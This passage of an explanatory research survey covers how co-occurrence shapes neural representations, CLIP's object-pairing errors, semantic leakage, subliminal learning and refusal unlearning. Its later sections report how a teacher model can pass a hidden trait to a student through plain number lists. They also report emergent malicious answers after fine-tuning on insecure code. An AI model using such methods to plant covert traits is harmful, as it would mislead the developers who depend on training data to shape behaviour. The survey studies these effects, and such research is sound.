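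Suppose "horse" and "saddle" always appear together and the network has only one number to represent both. It can give each word a weight of 0.71, so the squared length ‖w‖² and the dot product are both 0.5. When both words are present, each gets 0.5 from its own signal and 0.5 from the other word, which add up to 1, so the network rebuilds both perfectly. More generally, if all the variation in the data fits into the available dimensions, the best linear network makes the interference exactly proportional to the signal, and the two add up to the correct value. Real text only approximates this condition, so some interference remains harmful, but a negative constant combined with the ReLU filters out much of it.

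Two conditions favour this solution. The first is a tight bottleneck, where the network has too few dimensions to store each word separately. Prieto and colleagues tested this on artificial data with twelve "months" whose correlations ran in a cycle. With fewer than six dimensions, the network arranged the months in a circle that followed their correlations. With six to ten, it put them in opposite pairs and used the ReLU to remove the interference. With twelve, it gave each month its own dimension.

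The other condition is weight decay, a common training penalty on the sum of the squared weights. In the horse and saddle example, the penalty is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 for sharing one number and 2 for using two separate directions of length 1. The total penalty for a linear network that uses shared components equals the number of dimensions. If a network instead gives every word a direction of about length 1 and filters the interference, the penalty is roughly the number of words. With 10,000 words and 200 dimensions, the penalties are 200 and roughly 10,000. In the experiments on real text, words with related meanings clustered together at 200 dimensions. The clusters weakened at 800 dimensions but reappeared with weight decay.

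Word frequency also affects the geometry. As the number of dimensions grew, the vectors for the months became nearly orthogonal, while those for the rarer Roman numerals still overlapped in an ordered pattern. Rare concepts may therefore be the last to separate from the concepts they usually appear with as dimensions are added.

### When the usual partner is absent

"Christmas" is one of the words whose reconstruction depends on the other words in the input. When it was the only word, the autoencoder reconstructed it with a value of 0.2 instead of 1. In real passages, words such as "December" and "Day" raised this value, and interference improved the reconstruction in 81% of the validation samples that contained "Christmas".

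In a made-up example, the signal for "Christmas" is 0.5 and the constant is −0.3, so the word alone gets 0.2. If "December" adds 0.2 and "Day" adds 0.1, the total is 0.5. When those two words appear without "Christmas", the constant cancels their combined 0.3, and the network correctly leaves "Christmas" out. But if a passage mentions Christmas in July, and "July" contributes −0.2, the total is 0 and the network leaves "Christmas" out even though it is there. Prieto and colleagues describe the same trade-off in their trained network, which avoids false positives but produces weaker reconstructions in unusual contexts.

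Other words relied on context even more. The network could barely rebuild "Beatles" and the surnames of the band's members when they appeared alone, yet it captured more than half of their variation in real passages. Words such as "barometric" helped the network rebuild "mbar" (millibar) in every validation sample that contained it, but the network could not rebuild "mbar" in unusual contexts.

The network can also make the opposite error and add a concept that is absent. In the horse and saddle example, a horse without a saddle produces 0.5 for each word, which is too low for "horse" and too high for "saddle". A negative constant can suppress the false output for "saddle", but it also weakens the output for "horse".

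Shared directions also make editing difficult. In the same example, deleting the one shared number to remove "horse" would also remove "saddle", which is entanglement in the strict sense. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) states more generally that modifying one feature inevitably perturbs others that share its directions, and distinguishes incidental from structural interference.

A word's position among related words is a poor indicator of how well the network represents it. Prieto and colleagues found that even the words for which the network captured less than 30% of the variation formed meaningful clusters when selected on their own. The network had learned each word's category before it could reliably detect the word itself.

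### What these models leave out

Co-occurrence counts ignore grammar. "A horse without a saddle" adds one to the count for "horse" and "saddle", just as "a horse with a saddle" does. Transformers, the networks behind current language models, can use the difference because attention updates each word's representation at every layer with information from the words before it. For example, given only the word "May", Gemma 2 2B placed it off the circle of months in every layer. When the prompt identified the word as a month, the distortion faded over successive layers.

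In *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026) predicted a transformer's average representations of 1,000 frequent tokens using only the model's fixed weights and the average attention each token pays to the others. In GPT-2, a small model from 2019, the cosine similarity between the predicted and actual representations was above 0.9 through the middle layers and above 0.75 in the last layer. When they replaced the attention averages with counts of how often words appear within five words of each other, the predictions were less accurate in all three models they compared, the largest of which had 14 billion parameters. Co-occurrence therefore explains part of the average geometry, but the model's attention patterns explain more.

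The role of context also grows during training. Adler and colleagues took Pythia language models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters, from different stages of training, and replaced their attention with its averages. Early in training, this did not change how well the models predicted text. The original and altered models began to diverge at about the time the models learned to continue patterns from earlier in the prompt, and the gap then widened. A trained model may therefore start from an association between "nurse" and "she" but still use a "he" from earlier in the sentence.

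Nobody has yet derived the geometry of a full transformer from its training data. Nava and Wyart call this an open challenge. Prieto and colleagues found clusters and a circle of months in a small transformer, but they trained it to list the words it had already seen. That task is closer to their autoencoder's task than to predicting the next word.

Similar shapes can arise without co-occurrence. Prieto and colleagues trained a network to add whole numbers on a 113-hour clock, so that 112 + 2 gives 1. Each pair of numbers appeared only once, so no two numbers were correlated. The network still arranged them in circles because it used sines and cosines to do the addition. *Structure Before Collapse* (2026) examines when meaningful geometry can emerge without co-occurrence in next-word prediction. A circle or cluster inside a large model is therefore weak evidence that co-occurrence produced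 it, unless the training text shows the same pattern, as Wikipedia does for the months.

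## Image recognition that depends on familiar pairings

CLIP recognises an object less reliably when the object appears alongside things it is not usually seen with. In July 2025, Qu and Xie measured this by counting which words appear together in the captions of CLIP's training data, then testing the model on pictures of common and uncommon pairs. Later tests found similar gaps in other image models and in assistants that answer questions about pictures. The size of the effect is less certain, because unusual pictures can also be harder for other reasons.

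### Common and uncommon pairs

Qu and Xie used a CLIP model trained on LAION-400M, whose captions are public. They reduced each caption to the dictionary forms of its words, kept the 21,718 words that appeared more than 10,000 times, and calculated the PMI of every pair. Raw pair counts would have been misleading because rare pairs often contain a rare object, and CLIP is worse at recognising rare objects whatever they are paired with. With PMI, even a pair of common words can score low.

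The test used 200,000 pairs, each combining an object from ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes, with a second thing that was not an ImageNet class. Some of the pairs had never appeared together in a caption. A language model wrote a caption for each pair, the image generator Flux.1-dev drew it, and CLIP had to pick the object's class out of all 1,000. For example, CLIP recognised a loudspeaker with a cable wrapped around its base, but mistook one with butter dripping onto it for a joystick.

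CLIP's accuracy was 14 percentage points lower for the 5% of pictures with the lowest PMI than for the 5% with the highest. The correlation between PMI and accuracy was 0.97. A correlation that high must be for averages over groups of pictures with similar PMI, because CLIP gets any single picture either right or wrong. For single pictures, a 14-point gap between the extremes implies a correlation below 0.1, so PMI is almost no help in predicting whether CLIP will recognise a particular loudspeaker.

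Larger models narrowed the gap only slightly, from 14.8 points in the smallest of four CLIP models trained on the same data to 13.4 in the largest. Collecting more captions is not a practical way to cover every combination either, because 21,718 words form about 236 million pairs and 1.7 trillion triples. Examples quickly become scarce as combinations get more specific. *SuperCLIP* (2025) reports that 216 of 10 million web captions mentioned a cat and a car, and only 6 of those described the cat as orange or grey.

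### Generated pictures and real photographs

The main weakness of this test is that Flux also learned from web data. If Flux draws objects badly in unusual pairings, such as a loudspeaker with butter on it, CLIP's accuracy will fall as PMI falls, even if CLIP handles all pairs equally well. Qu and Xie found the pictures realistic but acknowledged this problem.

Their second test partly addresses the concern that Flux may have drawn objects worse in unusual pairings. They pasted a small picture of another object, at most a tenth of the size of the photograph, at a random place in real ImageNet photographs, and CLIP had to name the photographed object. CLIP was 10 points more accurate on high-PMI pairs than on low-PMI pairs, and the correlation between PMI and accuracy was 0.75. Flux also drew the pasted objects, but each one alone on a white background, so the photograph could not have affected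 how well it drew them. However, pasting produces odd scenes, and some objects may be more distracting than others wherever they appear.

*Stranger Things* (Gairola, Xie and colleagues, 2026) used unedited photographs. It counted how often 80 kinds of object appear together in COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with objects labelled by people. It measured these pairings with normalised PMI, which is PMI divided by −ln Pᵢⱼ, where Pᵢⱼ is the share of images containing both objects. This division keeps the value between −1 and 1. In the hypothetical captions used earlier to explain PMI, "horse" and "saddle" score 0.66 and "horse" and "farrier" score 0.31, although the farrier pair, which was based on three captions, had the higher PMI.

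For each kind of object, they compared photographs containing its most typical companions (the top fifth) with photographs containing its least typical ones (the bottom fifth):

| Model | What it does | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | matches images and text; 400 million training pairs | 9.5 |
| OpenCLIP | the same; 2 billion training pairs | 11.0 |
| DINOv3 with a linear probe | learns from unlabelled images | 8.6 |
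| Grounding DINO | finds objects named in a text | 6.3 |
| Co-DINO, smaller network | finds objects from a fixed list | 9.5 |
| Co-DINO, larger network | the same | 5.4 |

The accuracy measures differ between kinds of model, so only models of the same kind are comparable. OpenCLIP had a network the same size as CLIP's and five times as much training data, but its gap was no smaller.

Some of the gap may come from the photographs themselves, since an object in an unusual place may also be smaller or partly hidden. Gairola and colleagues took a Co-DINO model trained on COCO and tested it on photographs from another collection, Objects365. The gap was 2.4 points when they ranked object pairs by co-occurrence in COCO, and 4.6 when they ranked them by co-occurrence in Objects365. If the gap came only from pairings the model had learned from COCO, the COCO ranking should have produced the larger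 gap.

To control the scenes more closely, the researchers also generated 5,523 pictures of an object with up to five companions, either all typical or all atypical. They scored models on F1, a measure that counts both missed and falsely reported objects. On typical scenes, a DINOv3 model fine-tuned on COCO scored 91.3 with no companions and 88.6 with four. On atypical scenes, its score fell from 92.0 with no companions to 48.0 with four.

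These pictures also came from an image generator, so the researchers checked whether people had the same difficulty. In an early version of the test, people named the main object in 98.3% of scenes where it was alone and 97.3% of scenes where it appeared with objects that never accompany it in COCO. The DINOv3 model's rate fell from 98.0% to 67.0%. Poor drawing would have confused people too, so this result is stronger evidence than the pasted pictures that the problem is in the model.

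### Training on unusual pairs

If familiar pairings cause the errors, training on unfamiliar ones should reduce them. Qu and Xie fine-tuned CLIP on ImageNet photographs with objects pasted into them. The gap fell from 10 points to 1 on new photographs edited in the same way. But on the fully generated pictures, the link between PMI and accuracy was almost the same as after fine-tuning on unedited photographs. CLIP may have learned to ignore small pasted pictures without getting better at recognising objects in unfamiliar pairings.

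Gairola and colleagues deliberately pasted in objects that seldom appear with the largest object in a photograph. The probability of choosing an object was proportional to

exp[3.5 × (1 − NPMI)/2]

where NPMI is the pair's normalised PMI. An object that never appears with the main one counts as −1, which makes it about 14 times as likely to be chosen as an object with an NPMI of 0.5. The researchers also added some generated scenes of atypical pairs near the end of training.

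For DINOv3, this cut the gap on the generated test from 22.2 points to −0.8, but the gap on real COCO photographs only fell from 5.5 to 3.9. Pasting objects without favouring unusual ones brought the gaps to −0.7 and 4.1, so favouring unusual ones added little. The generated test pictures came from the same process as the extra training scenes. In both studies, training on edited pictures nearly eliminated the gap on similar pictures but had much less effect on other pictures. Neither study tried this during CLIP's original training, when the model learns most of its associations.

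### Animals on unusual backgrounds

The best-known earlier test, CounterAnimal, concerned backgrounds. In 2024 Wang and colleagues collected animal photographs from iNaturalist, a website where people share wildlife sightings, and labelled the backgrounds by hand. For each animal, they kept photographs with two backgrounds, the one on which a particular CLIP model did best and the one on which it did worst, provided its accuracy on the two differed by more than five percentage points. The test set has 13,100 photographs of 45 kinds of animal. The model used for the selection recognised 88% of vultures against the sky but 42% of those in trees. Its overall accuracy fell from 67% on the "easy" backgrounds to 37% on the "hard" ones.

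Other CLIP models, which were not used to select the photographs, lost between 9 and 24 points. Larger models and models trained on more carefully filtered data lost less. More data of the same kind made little difference. One network lost 20.9 points after training on LAION-400M and 20.0 after training on LAION's two-billion-pair set. A network of the same design trained only on ImageNet lost 10.0, which Wang and colleagues took as a sign that CLIP relies more on these backgrounds. But they had picked the photographs using a CLIP model's mistakes, which a different kind of model would be less likely to repeat.

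Two 2025 studies suggest that backgrounds explain only part of the drop. In *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?*, Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) cut out the animals and placed them on a plain grey background. For one CLIP model, this reduced the gap between the easy and hard photographs from 15.0 to 8.5 points. More than half the gap remained, so the hard photographs probably show the animals themselves less clearly.

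*Concept Regions Matter* (Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi, 2025) uses a method that finds the part of an image responsible for CLIP's answer. The method attributed 6.23% of errors on the easy photographs and 7.26% of errors on the hard ones to the background. CLIP misclassified 32.1% of the easy photographs and 46.6% of the hard ones, so background errors affected about 2.0% of all easy photographs and 3.4% of all hard ones. By this measure, background errors explain only 1.4 points of the 14.5-point gap in error rates between the two sets. Most errors were between similar classes, such as jaguar and cheetah.

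That probably underestimates the background's contribution. If CLIP can't distinguish a polar bear from a brown bear by the animal alone, snow in the background may lead it to the right answer. When the snow is missing and CLIP chooses "brown bear", the method will attribute the error to the animal, even though snow would have prevented it. Placing both groups on grey removes this help from each, so it is the better test of how much the background contributes.

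Agarwal and colleagues also used an image-editing model to put objects from 33 ImageNet classes on 20 different backgrounds. CLIP's accuracy fell by an average of 24 points, but some classes were barely affected and others lost more than 50. Backgrounds had more influence when the objects were smaller. Across 18 CLIP-type models, they accounted for 14–36% of errors at the original size and 28–51% at the smaller size.

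### Purple lemons

CLIP can also assign the wrong attribute to an object because of another object in the picture. *When are Lemons Purple?* (2022) tested this with 494 pictures of two different fruits or vegetables side by side on a white background. CLIP had to choose the colour of one of them from red, yellow, purple, green and orange, so random guessing would have been right 20% of the time. CLIP was right 93% of the time when the picture showed only one object. When it showed two, CLIP was right 1% of the time and chose the other object's colour 93% of the time.

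The error depends on the usual link between an object and its colour, which lets "purple" match an eggplant that the text doesn't mention. If the lemon is red and the eggplant green, neither colour follows from the word "lemon", so CLIP should have no strong preference between them. Consistent with this, CLIP chose the correct object's colour 44% of the time and the other object's 52% of the time in pictures with unnatural colours.

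The same error occurred with parts of objects, such as a cat's tail or a camera's lens. It was also common in ordinary photographs. When the researchers examined 100 of CLIP's mistakes on questions about colour, they attributed about half to this effect. Models trained to generate text generally did better than those trained to match images with captions. The best of them, OFA, named the right colour for 86% of the fruit and vegetables in natural colours.

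The researchers then added a layer to CLIP that combined the image and the text, and trained it to answer questions about photographs. Its accuracy with two objects rose from 1% to 35% when the objects had their natural colours, but fell from 44% to 22% when they had unnatural ones. With unnatural colours, the model mostly chose colours that were not in the picture. According to the paper, the training may simply have taught the model which colours objects usually have, in which case it would call a lemon yellow more often, even when the lemon is red.

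*Enhancing Concept Localization in CLIP-based Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) tested whether CLIP could distinguish concepts visible in an image from those merely typical of the kind of object shown. In 40–50% of cases, CLIP scored images without the concept above images with it. A system that uses CLIP to check for a tail may therefore report one in a picture of a fox whose tail is hidden.

### Assistants that answer questions about images

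Many assistants combine an image encoder with a language model, and the encoder's errors can carry over to the language model. Qu and Xie trained a version of LLaVA-1.5, an open assistant, using the CLIP encoder from LAION-400M. They scored each question by averaging the PMI of all pairs of words in the question and its correct answer. For "Who is wearing glasses?" with the answer "woman", the words are "wear", "glasses" and "woman".

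On open-ended questions about photographs, accuracy was 15 points lower for the 5% of questions with the lowest PMI than for the 5% with the highest. The gap was also 15 points on questions that required reading text in an image, but only 4 on yes-or-no questions. With OpenAI's CLIP, the two 15-point gaps were 13 and 10 points respectively, even though the PMI values still came from LAION. OpenAI's training data and LAION probably contain similar pairings. Larger CLIP encoders reduced the gaps by less than two points. All these questions came from existing tests, so those about unusual combinations may also have been harder in other ways.

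Qu and Xie also concluded that LLaVA is biased towards "yes" when a question mentions things that often appear together. When the correct answer was "yes", LLaVA gave it more often as the PMI of the question's words rose, with a correlation of 0.77. But the same pattern would appear if LLaVA were simply better at recognising familiar combinations. Separating the two explanations requires questions whose correct answer is "no".

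Khayatan, Parekh and colleagues (2026), in *When Prompts Override Vision*, asked such questions. For each photograph, they looked for the missing object with the highest total PMI with the objects present. In a baseball scene, this was a baseball cap. They then asked whether it was there, and asked the same about an object that was present and an unrelated one that was not, such as a statue. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on one of their two sets of 3,000 images:

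| Assistant | Average for present and unrelated objects | Missing objects that fit the scene |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 93.0 | 54.6 |
| Molmo-7B-D | 91.5 | 61.2 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 96.4 | 64.9 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 95.2 | 86.8 |

These results support the idea that the assistants are biased towards answering "yes" about objects that fit the scene. Some of the labels may be wrong, since other models produced the labels for absent objects, and those models are more likely to miss a cap at a baseball game than a statue. But Qwen2-VL's answers matched the labels 86.8% of the time, so mislabelling is unlikely to explain the much lower scores of the others. All four assistants are far smaller than current commercial ones, so their results are a poor guide to how often commercial assistants make the same mistake.

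Leading questions made the errors more frequent. When Khayatan and colleagues asked about a detail of the missing object, such as the logo on the batter's cap, the object's absence was mentioned in 59.3% of Qwen2-VL's answers and 29.1% of Molmo's.

Newer assistants may depend less on familiar pairings. In Gairola and colleagues' generated scenes, the gaps for LLaVA-OneVision were smaller than those for CLIP and did not grow with the number of accompanying objects, though the researchers scored the two models differently. Multiple images present a further difficulty. In *Fine-Grained Multi-Image Object Hallucination Benchmark*, Jo and Lee (2026) varied the number of images, how strongly the context suggested an object, and how hard the objects were to see. They traced the resulting errors partly to the assistants' difficulty tracking objects across images, which can make an assistant report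 an object that is absent even if it recognises each image correctly.

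## Irrelevant associations in what language models write and learn

An assistant that wrongly reports a baseball cap at a baseball game has made a plausible guess, but a language model's answer can also be influenced by a word in the prompt that has no bearing on the question. In 2024, GPT-4o completed a prompt about a man who likes yellow by saying he was a school bus driver. Fine-tuning, in which developers train an existing model further on a smaller dataset, can create stranger associations. For example, a model can learn a preference for owls from lists of numbers.

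### Semantic leakage

*Does Liking Yellow Imply Driving a School Bus?* (Gonen, Blevins and colleagues, 2024) introduced the term semantic leakage for cases where a word in the prompt makes a model's output more closely related to that word than one would expect in natural text. For example, given a prompt about a man who likes koalas, GPT-4o wrote that his favourite food was eucalyptus leaves. Given a prompt about a woman who got cold feet about speaking and injured herself the next day, it wrote that she had injured her ankle.

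To measure the effect, the researchers wrote 109 pairs of prompts. One prompt in each pair includes an irrelevant word ("He likes koalas. His favorite food is") and the other omits it ("His favorite food is"). An embedding model measures how similar each completion is to the word "koalas". The pair scores 1 if the koala prompt produced the more similar completion, 0 if the other prompt did, and 0.5 for a tie. The leak rate is the average score as a percentage, so a model that ignores irrelevant words should get about 50%. If the completion moves towards the word in 65 of 100 pairs, away from it in 25 and neither way in 10, the leak rate is (65 + 0.5 × 10) / 100 = 70%. The leak rate measures how consistently completions move towards the word, but not how far.

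All 13 models, from OpenAI's GPT and Meta's Llama families, had leak rates above 50% on each of three similarity measures. GPT-4o's ranged from 70% to 85% across the measures. Llama models trained to follow instructions generally had higher leak rates than versions trained only to predict text. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, the rate on one measure was 78.1% with instruction training and 69.6% without. Gonen and colleagues suggest this is because instruction training rewards specific answers over generic ones. Two people who did not know the study's purpose also compared the completions. For the largest Llama 3 model, the leak rate was 66.7% based on their judgements and 71–77% on the automatic measures. The automatic scores were therefore probably somewhat too high, but the effect was real.

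In *Scaling Down Semantic Leakage*, Smilga (2025) expected smaller models to show less semantic leakage because they learn fewer associations. She tested four Qwen2.5 models on 720 new prompts about colours. On one measure, the leak rate was 60.7% for the model with 0.5 billion parameters, 71.8% for 1.5 billion, 77.4% for 3 billion and 73.4% for 7 billion. The 3-billion model's score is inflated because it often repeated the colour in the prompt, putting "tangerine orange" candles on a cake with tangerine orange icing. The smallest model scored low partly because it ignored the prompt. It wrote that a woman looking at a house saw a "tree in the yard", whatever colour the house was. A low leak rate can therefore mean that a model makes little use of context, rather than that it can tell which parts are relevant.

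In *Guilt by Association*, Chen, West and Gonen (2026) tested in October 2026 whether an irrelevant trait still affects a model's answer when the trait belongs to somebody else. They wrote 246 prompts in three versions each, 738 in all. Two versions concern one person, identified by a pronoun or a name. In the third, Henry likes koalas and the model has to name Michael's favourite food. All nine models, eight small open ones and Gemini 2.5 Flash, still scored above 50% on the third version, and four scored higher on it than on the versions about one person. The bus driver answer could come from an attempt to build a coherent picture of a person, since someone who likes yellow might enjoy driving a yellow bus, but that cannot explain the results when the trait is Henry's and the question is about Michael. However, neighbouring sentences in real text are usually related, so a model trained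 to predict text has some reason to continue with koalas.

The same researchers used 1,160 separate prompts to test whether gender stereotypes spread in this way. They chose 124 things with a stereotyped gender, such as a cosmetics store, and had a person either use them ("Someone shopped at a cosmetics store") or pass them ("Someone walked past a cosmetics store"). They then asked for the person's likely gender. Most customers of a cosmetics store are women, so shopping there is reasonable evidence that someone is female, but walking past it is much weaker evidence. Yet the share of "female" answers rose from 14.2% for a neutral scene to 34.8% when the person passed something associated with women. Averaged over all the gendered things, passing them shifted answers towards the stereotype 73% as much as using them did.

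Chen and colleagues also measured how the first sentence changed the probability that four models would begin the next one with "she" or "he". Using the thing raised the log-odds of the stereotyped pronoun by 0.81 on average, and passing it raised them by 0.66. If "she" and "he" had been equally likely, these shifts would make the stereotyped pronoun 69% and 66% likely. None of these studies counted how often the words appear together in the models' training data, so co-occurrence is a likely but undemonstrated source of semantic leakage.

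### Subliminal learning and token entanglement

Semantic leakage from a word in the prompt stops when the user removes that word. But fine-tuning changes the model's weights, so an association it creates can affect any later conversation.

In subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025, a "teacher" model passes a trait to a "student" model through data that seems unrelated to the trait. Researchers usually give the teacher a system prompt (instructions that come before the user's message) telling it that it loves owls, and then ask it to continue lists of numbers. They discard every answer that contains anything other than numbers and fine-tune the student, normally a copy of the same original model as the teacher, on the remaining lists. The student then often names the owl as its favourite animal.

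In *It's Owl in the Numbers*, Zur, Loftus and colleagues attributed this to token entanglement. They found that raising the probability of "owl" also raises the probability of unrelated tokens such as "087". The reasoning, as *Was It Owl a Dream* describes it, is that a model's vocabulary has many more tokens than its last activations have dimensions, so some unrelated tokens have to share directions, as features do in superposition. If this is right, counting which words appear together on the web would not reveal the link.

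A toy example shows how such an overlap could work in both directions. A model scores each token by the dot product of its final activations with that token's output vector. Suppose the output vector is (1, 0) for "owl" and (0.6, 0.8) for "087". If the owl prompt adds (1, 0) to the teacher's activations, the score for "owl" rises by 1 and the score for "087" rises by 0.6, so the teacher writes "087" more often. If training on those lists adds (0.6, 0.8) to the student's activations, the score for "087" rises by 1 and the score for "owl" rises by 0.6.

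Velmurugan (2026) points out in *Subliminal Prompting Beyond Static Geometry* that a "link" between an animal and a number can mean several things. Their probabilities may rise together, their output vectors may point in similar directions, the animal may be readable from the model's activations, or those activations may determine which animal the model names. As with entanglement in general, evidence for one of these is not evidence for the others.

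Velmurugan measured each of them separately by telling Llama 3.1 models that they loved a certain number and then asking for their favourite animal. Across 18 animals and 1,110 numbers, the similarity of the output vectors had an average correlation with the animal's score of 0.19 in the 8-billion-parameter model and 0.11 in the 70-billion-parameter one. A correlation of 0.19 accounts for less than 4% of the variation. He also copied the activations at the end of one number prompt into another, halfway through the network. On a scale where 1 means that the answer fully follows the copied activations, the result was 0.04 in the smaller model and 0.77 in the larger one. This suggests that in the larger model, the number has largely determined the answer well before the output vectors are used. Velmurugan did not fine-tune any model, so these results are only indirect evidence about subliminal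 learning.

His tests on two Qwen models showed that the measurements can be misleading. Qwen splits numbers into separate digits, and averaging the digits' scores produced a positive link between animals and numbers. The link disappeared when he compared only numbers of the same length.

Evidence from fine-tuning also counts against token entanglement as a full explanation. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Schrodi and colleagues in which the trait still passed to the student when training used only tokens that were not entangled with it. Blank and colleagues propose that the link is instead a steering vector, a direction that can be added to a model's activations to change its behaviour. They computed the vector by averaging the change that the trait prompt makes to the teacher's activations, and found that the student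 learned a similar direction. When they removed the direction from the teacher while it was writing numbers, almost none of the trait reached the student. The trait also weakened by more than half when they undid the change along the student's own learned direction.

The vector also helped predict which traits would transfer. For each of 16 animals, the researchers added the vector to the original model and recorded how often the model then named the animal. This rate had a correlation of 0.75 with how often the trained student named it. On this account, the same direction affects both what the model writes about animals and, in arbitrary ways, which numbers it chooses. The entanglement is then between a concept and the model's behaviour on an unrelated task, and need not depend on any particular pair of tokens.

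Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, tested how much of the signal lies in the choice of numbers alone. They counted how often a biased teacher began its answers with each number, then filled new lists with random numbers drawn at those frequencies, which removed any pattern in their order. Students of the small model Pythia-160M still acquired 40–92% of the original effect, but students of four OLMo models with a billion parameters acquired only 5–36%. The Pythia result is consistent with token entanglement, but also with a steering vector, because a vector that changes the teacher's choice of numbers also changes their frequencies.

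Tang and colleagues found transfer between teachers and students that came from different models, which early experiments had suggested was impossible, but it was much weaker. When both were copies of the same Pythia model, 97% of students showed a stronger preference than every student in a control group, and the median gain among them was 35 percentage points. When the two models had started from different random weights and been trained on their data in a different order, 19% did, with a median gain of 0.8 points. Control groups are necessary because, as *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports, fine-tuning on data from a teacher with no preference can also change how likely a model is to express a trait.

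Data can carry a trait even when a student trained on it fails to learn that trait. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) searched for the system prompt under which a model would have been most likely to write the given lists. In their main test, 18 of 20 searches produced a prompt that named the right animal. The method also recovered animals from the lists of Llama 3 models whose students had barely changed. These students did acquire the preference when the researchers trained only their input embeddings.

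### Does subliminal learning depend on LoRA?

Most of these experiments used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a cheap method of fine-tuning. Instead of changing a matrix of weights W₀ directly, LoRA leaves it fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices:

W = W₀ + (α/r) BA

The rank r is the number of columns in B and rows in A, and α scales the change. If W₀ is a 4,000 × 4,000 matrix, full fine-tuning adjusts 16 million weights. LoRA at rank 8 adjusts 2 × 4,000 × 8 = 64,000 and can change the matrix along only eight directions.

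In June 2026, Nief, Fu and colleagues argued in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that subliminal learning occurs because LoRA restricts fine-tuning to low-rank updates. In their experiments, the effect was strongest at intermediate ranks, such as 8 for a preference for cats and 64 for owls. It was weaker at lower and higher ranks and disappeared under full fine-tuning.

In November, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) overturned this conclusion in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*. Nief and colleagues had used the same learning rate (the size of each training step) for every rank, but low ranks need larger steps. When Feng and colleagues tuned the learning rate separately for each rank, the effect was strongest at rank 1 and fell steadily as the rank rose. After training on 25,800 lists from a teacher model with a preference for cats, a rank-1 student named the cat as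 its favourite animal 87% of the time, and a fully fine-tuned student did so 3% of the time. With 500,000 different lists, however, full fine-tuning also transferred the preference strongly. Adding new lists was much more effective than repeating a small set many times.

Feng and colleagues suggest that the teacher's preference is a simple change that makes all of its lists more likely. A student with many adjustable weights and few examples can memorise the lists instead. Lowering the rank or using more distinct lists makes memorising harder. The researchers reported each student at the learning rate that produced the strongest preference, so their figures show how strong the effect can be, and ordinary fine-tuning may produce a weaker one.

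Other experiments also show that the effect does not require LoRA. Tang and colleagues found it in fully fine-tuned Pythia models. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), students based on Qwen3-VL, a model that handles text and images, became about 48 times as likely to give the teacher's preferred answer at LoRA rank 8 and 31 times as likely at rank 256.

Nief and colleagues also found that the effect depends on context, and this finding still stands. They trained students on lists from a wolf-loving teacher, using Qwen's default system prompt. At rank 32, the students mentioned wolves in 50.4% of answers with that prompt, 12.9% with no system prompt, and 19.9% with one that called the model ChatGPT. Feng and colleagues kept the default prompt in both training and testing, so their results do not test this finding. A test that changes the system prompt could miss a trait that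 appears in normal use.

Researchers also disagree about whether keeping a model close to its original state prevents the transfer. Feng and colleagues found that penalizing changes to the weights made the transfer stronger. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* reports that penalizing changes to the model's output probabilities, most strongly early in training, made the transfer substantially weaker. Developers therefore cannot assume that every such penalty will reduce the transfer.

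### Unlearning refusal in one domain

A trait can also spread when it appears openly in the training data but only in a narrow setting. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model to write insecure code and found that it also gave malicious answers to unrelated questions. They called this emergent misalignment.

Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2025), in *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment*, asked whether something similar happens when developers remove a behaviour. They took two small models that refuse certain requests and tried to stop the refusals in one domain only, either cybersecurity or "safety", a category of harmful requests drawn from public tests. They collected the model's own refusals in that domain and trained it to make them less likely. If ρ is the refusal's probability divided by its original probability, the penalty is

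(2/β) ln(1 + ρ^β)

where β is a constant. With β = 1, the penalty starts at 1.39 and falls to 0.19 once the refusal is a tenth as likely as before. It then has little further to fall, which limits the damage that continued training can do.

The table shows the percentage of prompts that one of the models, Mistral-7B, refused in each domain:

| Domain | Original model | Cybersecurity refusals unlearned | Safety refusals unlearned | Safety unlearned, with examples to retain |
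|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 67.0 | 6.0 | 10.0 | 69.5 |
| Safety | 94.0 | 64.0 | 36.6 | 40.9 |
| Bias | 96.5 | 94.5 | 39.5 | 56.5 |
| Toxicity | 100.0 | 99.0 | 96.5 | 94.0 |
| Medical and legal | 45.8 | 39.6 | 16.7 | 26.0 |
| Privacy | 28.0 | 28.0 | 9.5 | 18.0 |
| Sensitive content | 22.8 | 23.7 | 16.7 | 33.3 |

Unlearning cybersecurity refusals mainly affected safety refusals, but unlearning safety refusals affected almost every domain. It caused a larger relative drop in cybersecurity refusals (85%) than in safety refusals (61%). The other model, Qwen2.5-7B, showed a similar pattern. Adding examples of refusals from the other domains to the training data, as in the last column, fully restored cybersecurity refusals but only partly restored bias refusals. These results show that refusals in different domains depend on one another. They do not show that the model became malicious,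 as Betley and colleagues' model did, because a model can answer more requests without intending harm or giving hostile answers.

Mushtaq and colleagues then looked for a warning sign in the original model. For each domain, they took an early layer's activations for 200 prompts and used the main direction of variation as the domain's concept vector. They compared each vector with the activations for prompts from other domains. In Mistral, the cybersecurity vector was most similar to safety prompts, while the safety vector overlapped with all the other domains. This matches the broad pattern in the table.

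The match is weak evidence that overlap predicts the damage. The researchers compared only two vectors, showed the similarities for one model at one layer, and gave no figure for the correlation. The overlap also doesn't explain why, after safety unlearning, refusals of toxic requests fell by only 3.5 points while those concerning bias fell by 57, when the safety vector overlapped with both. Concept vectors can also be unreliable.

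### Treating a persona as a spurious factor

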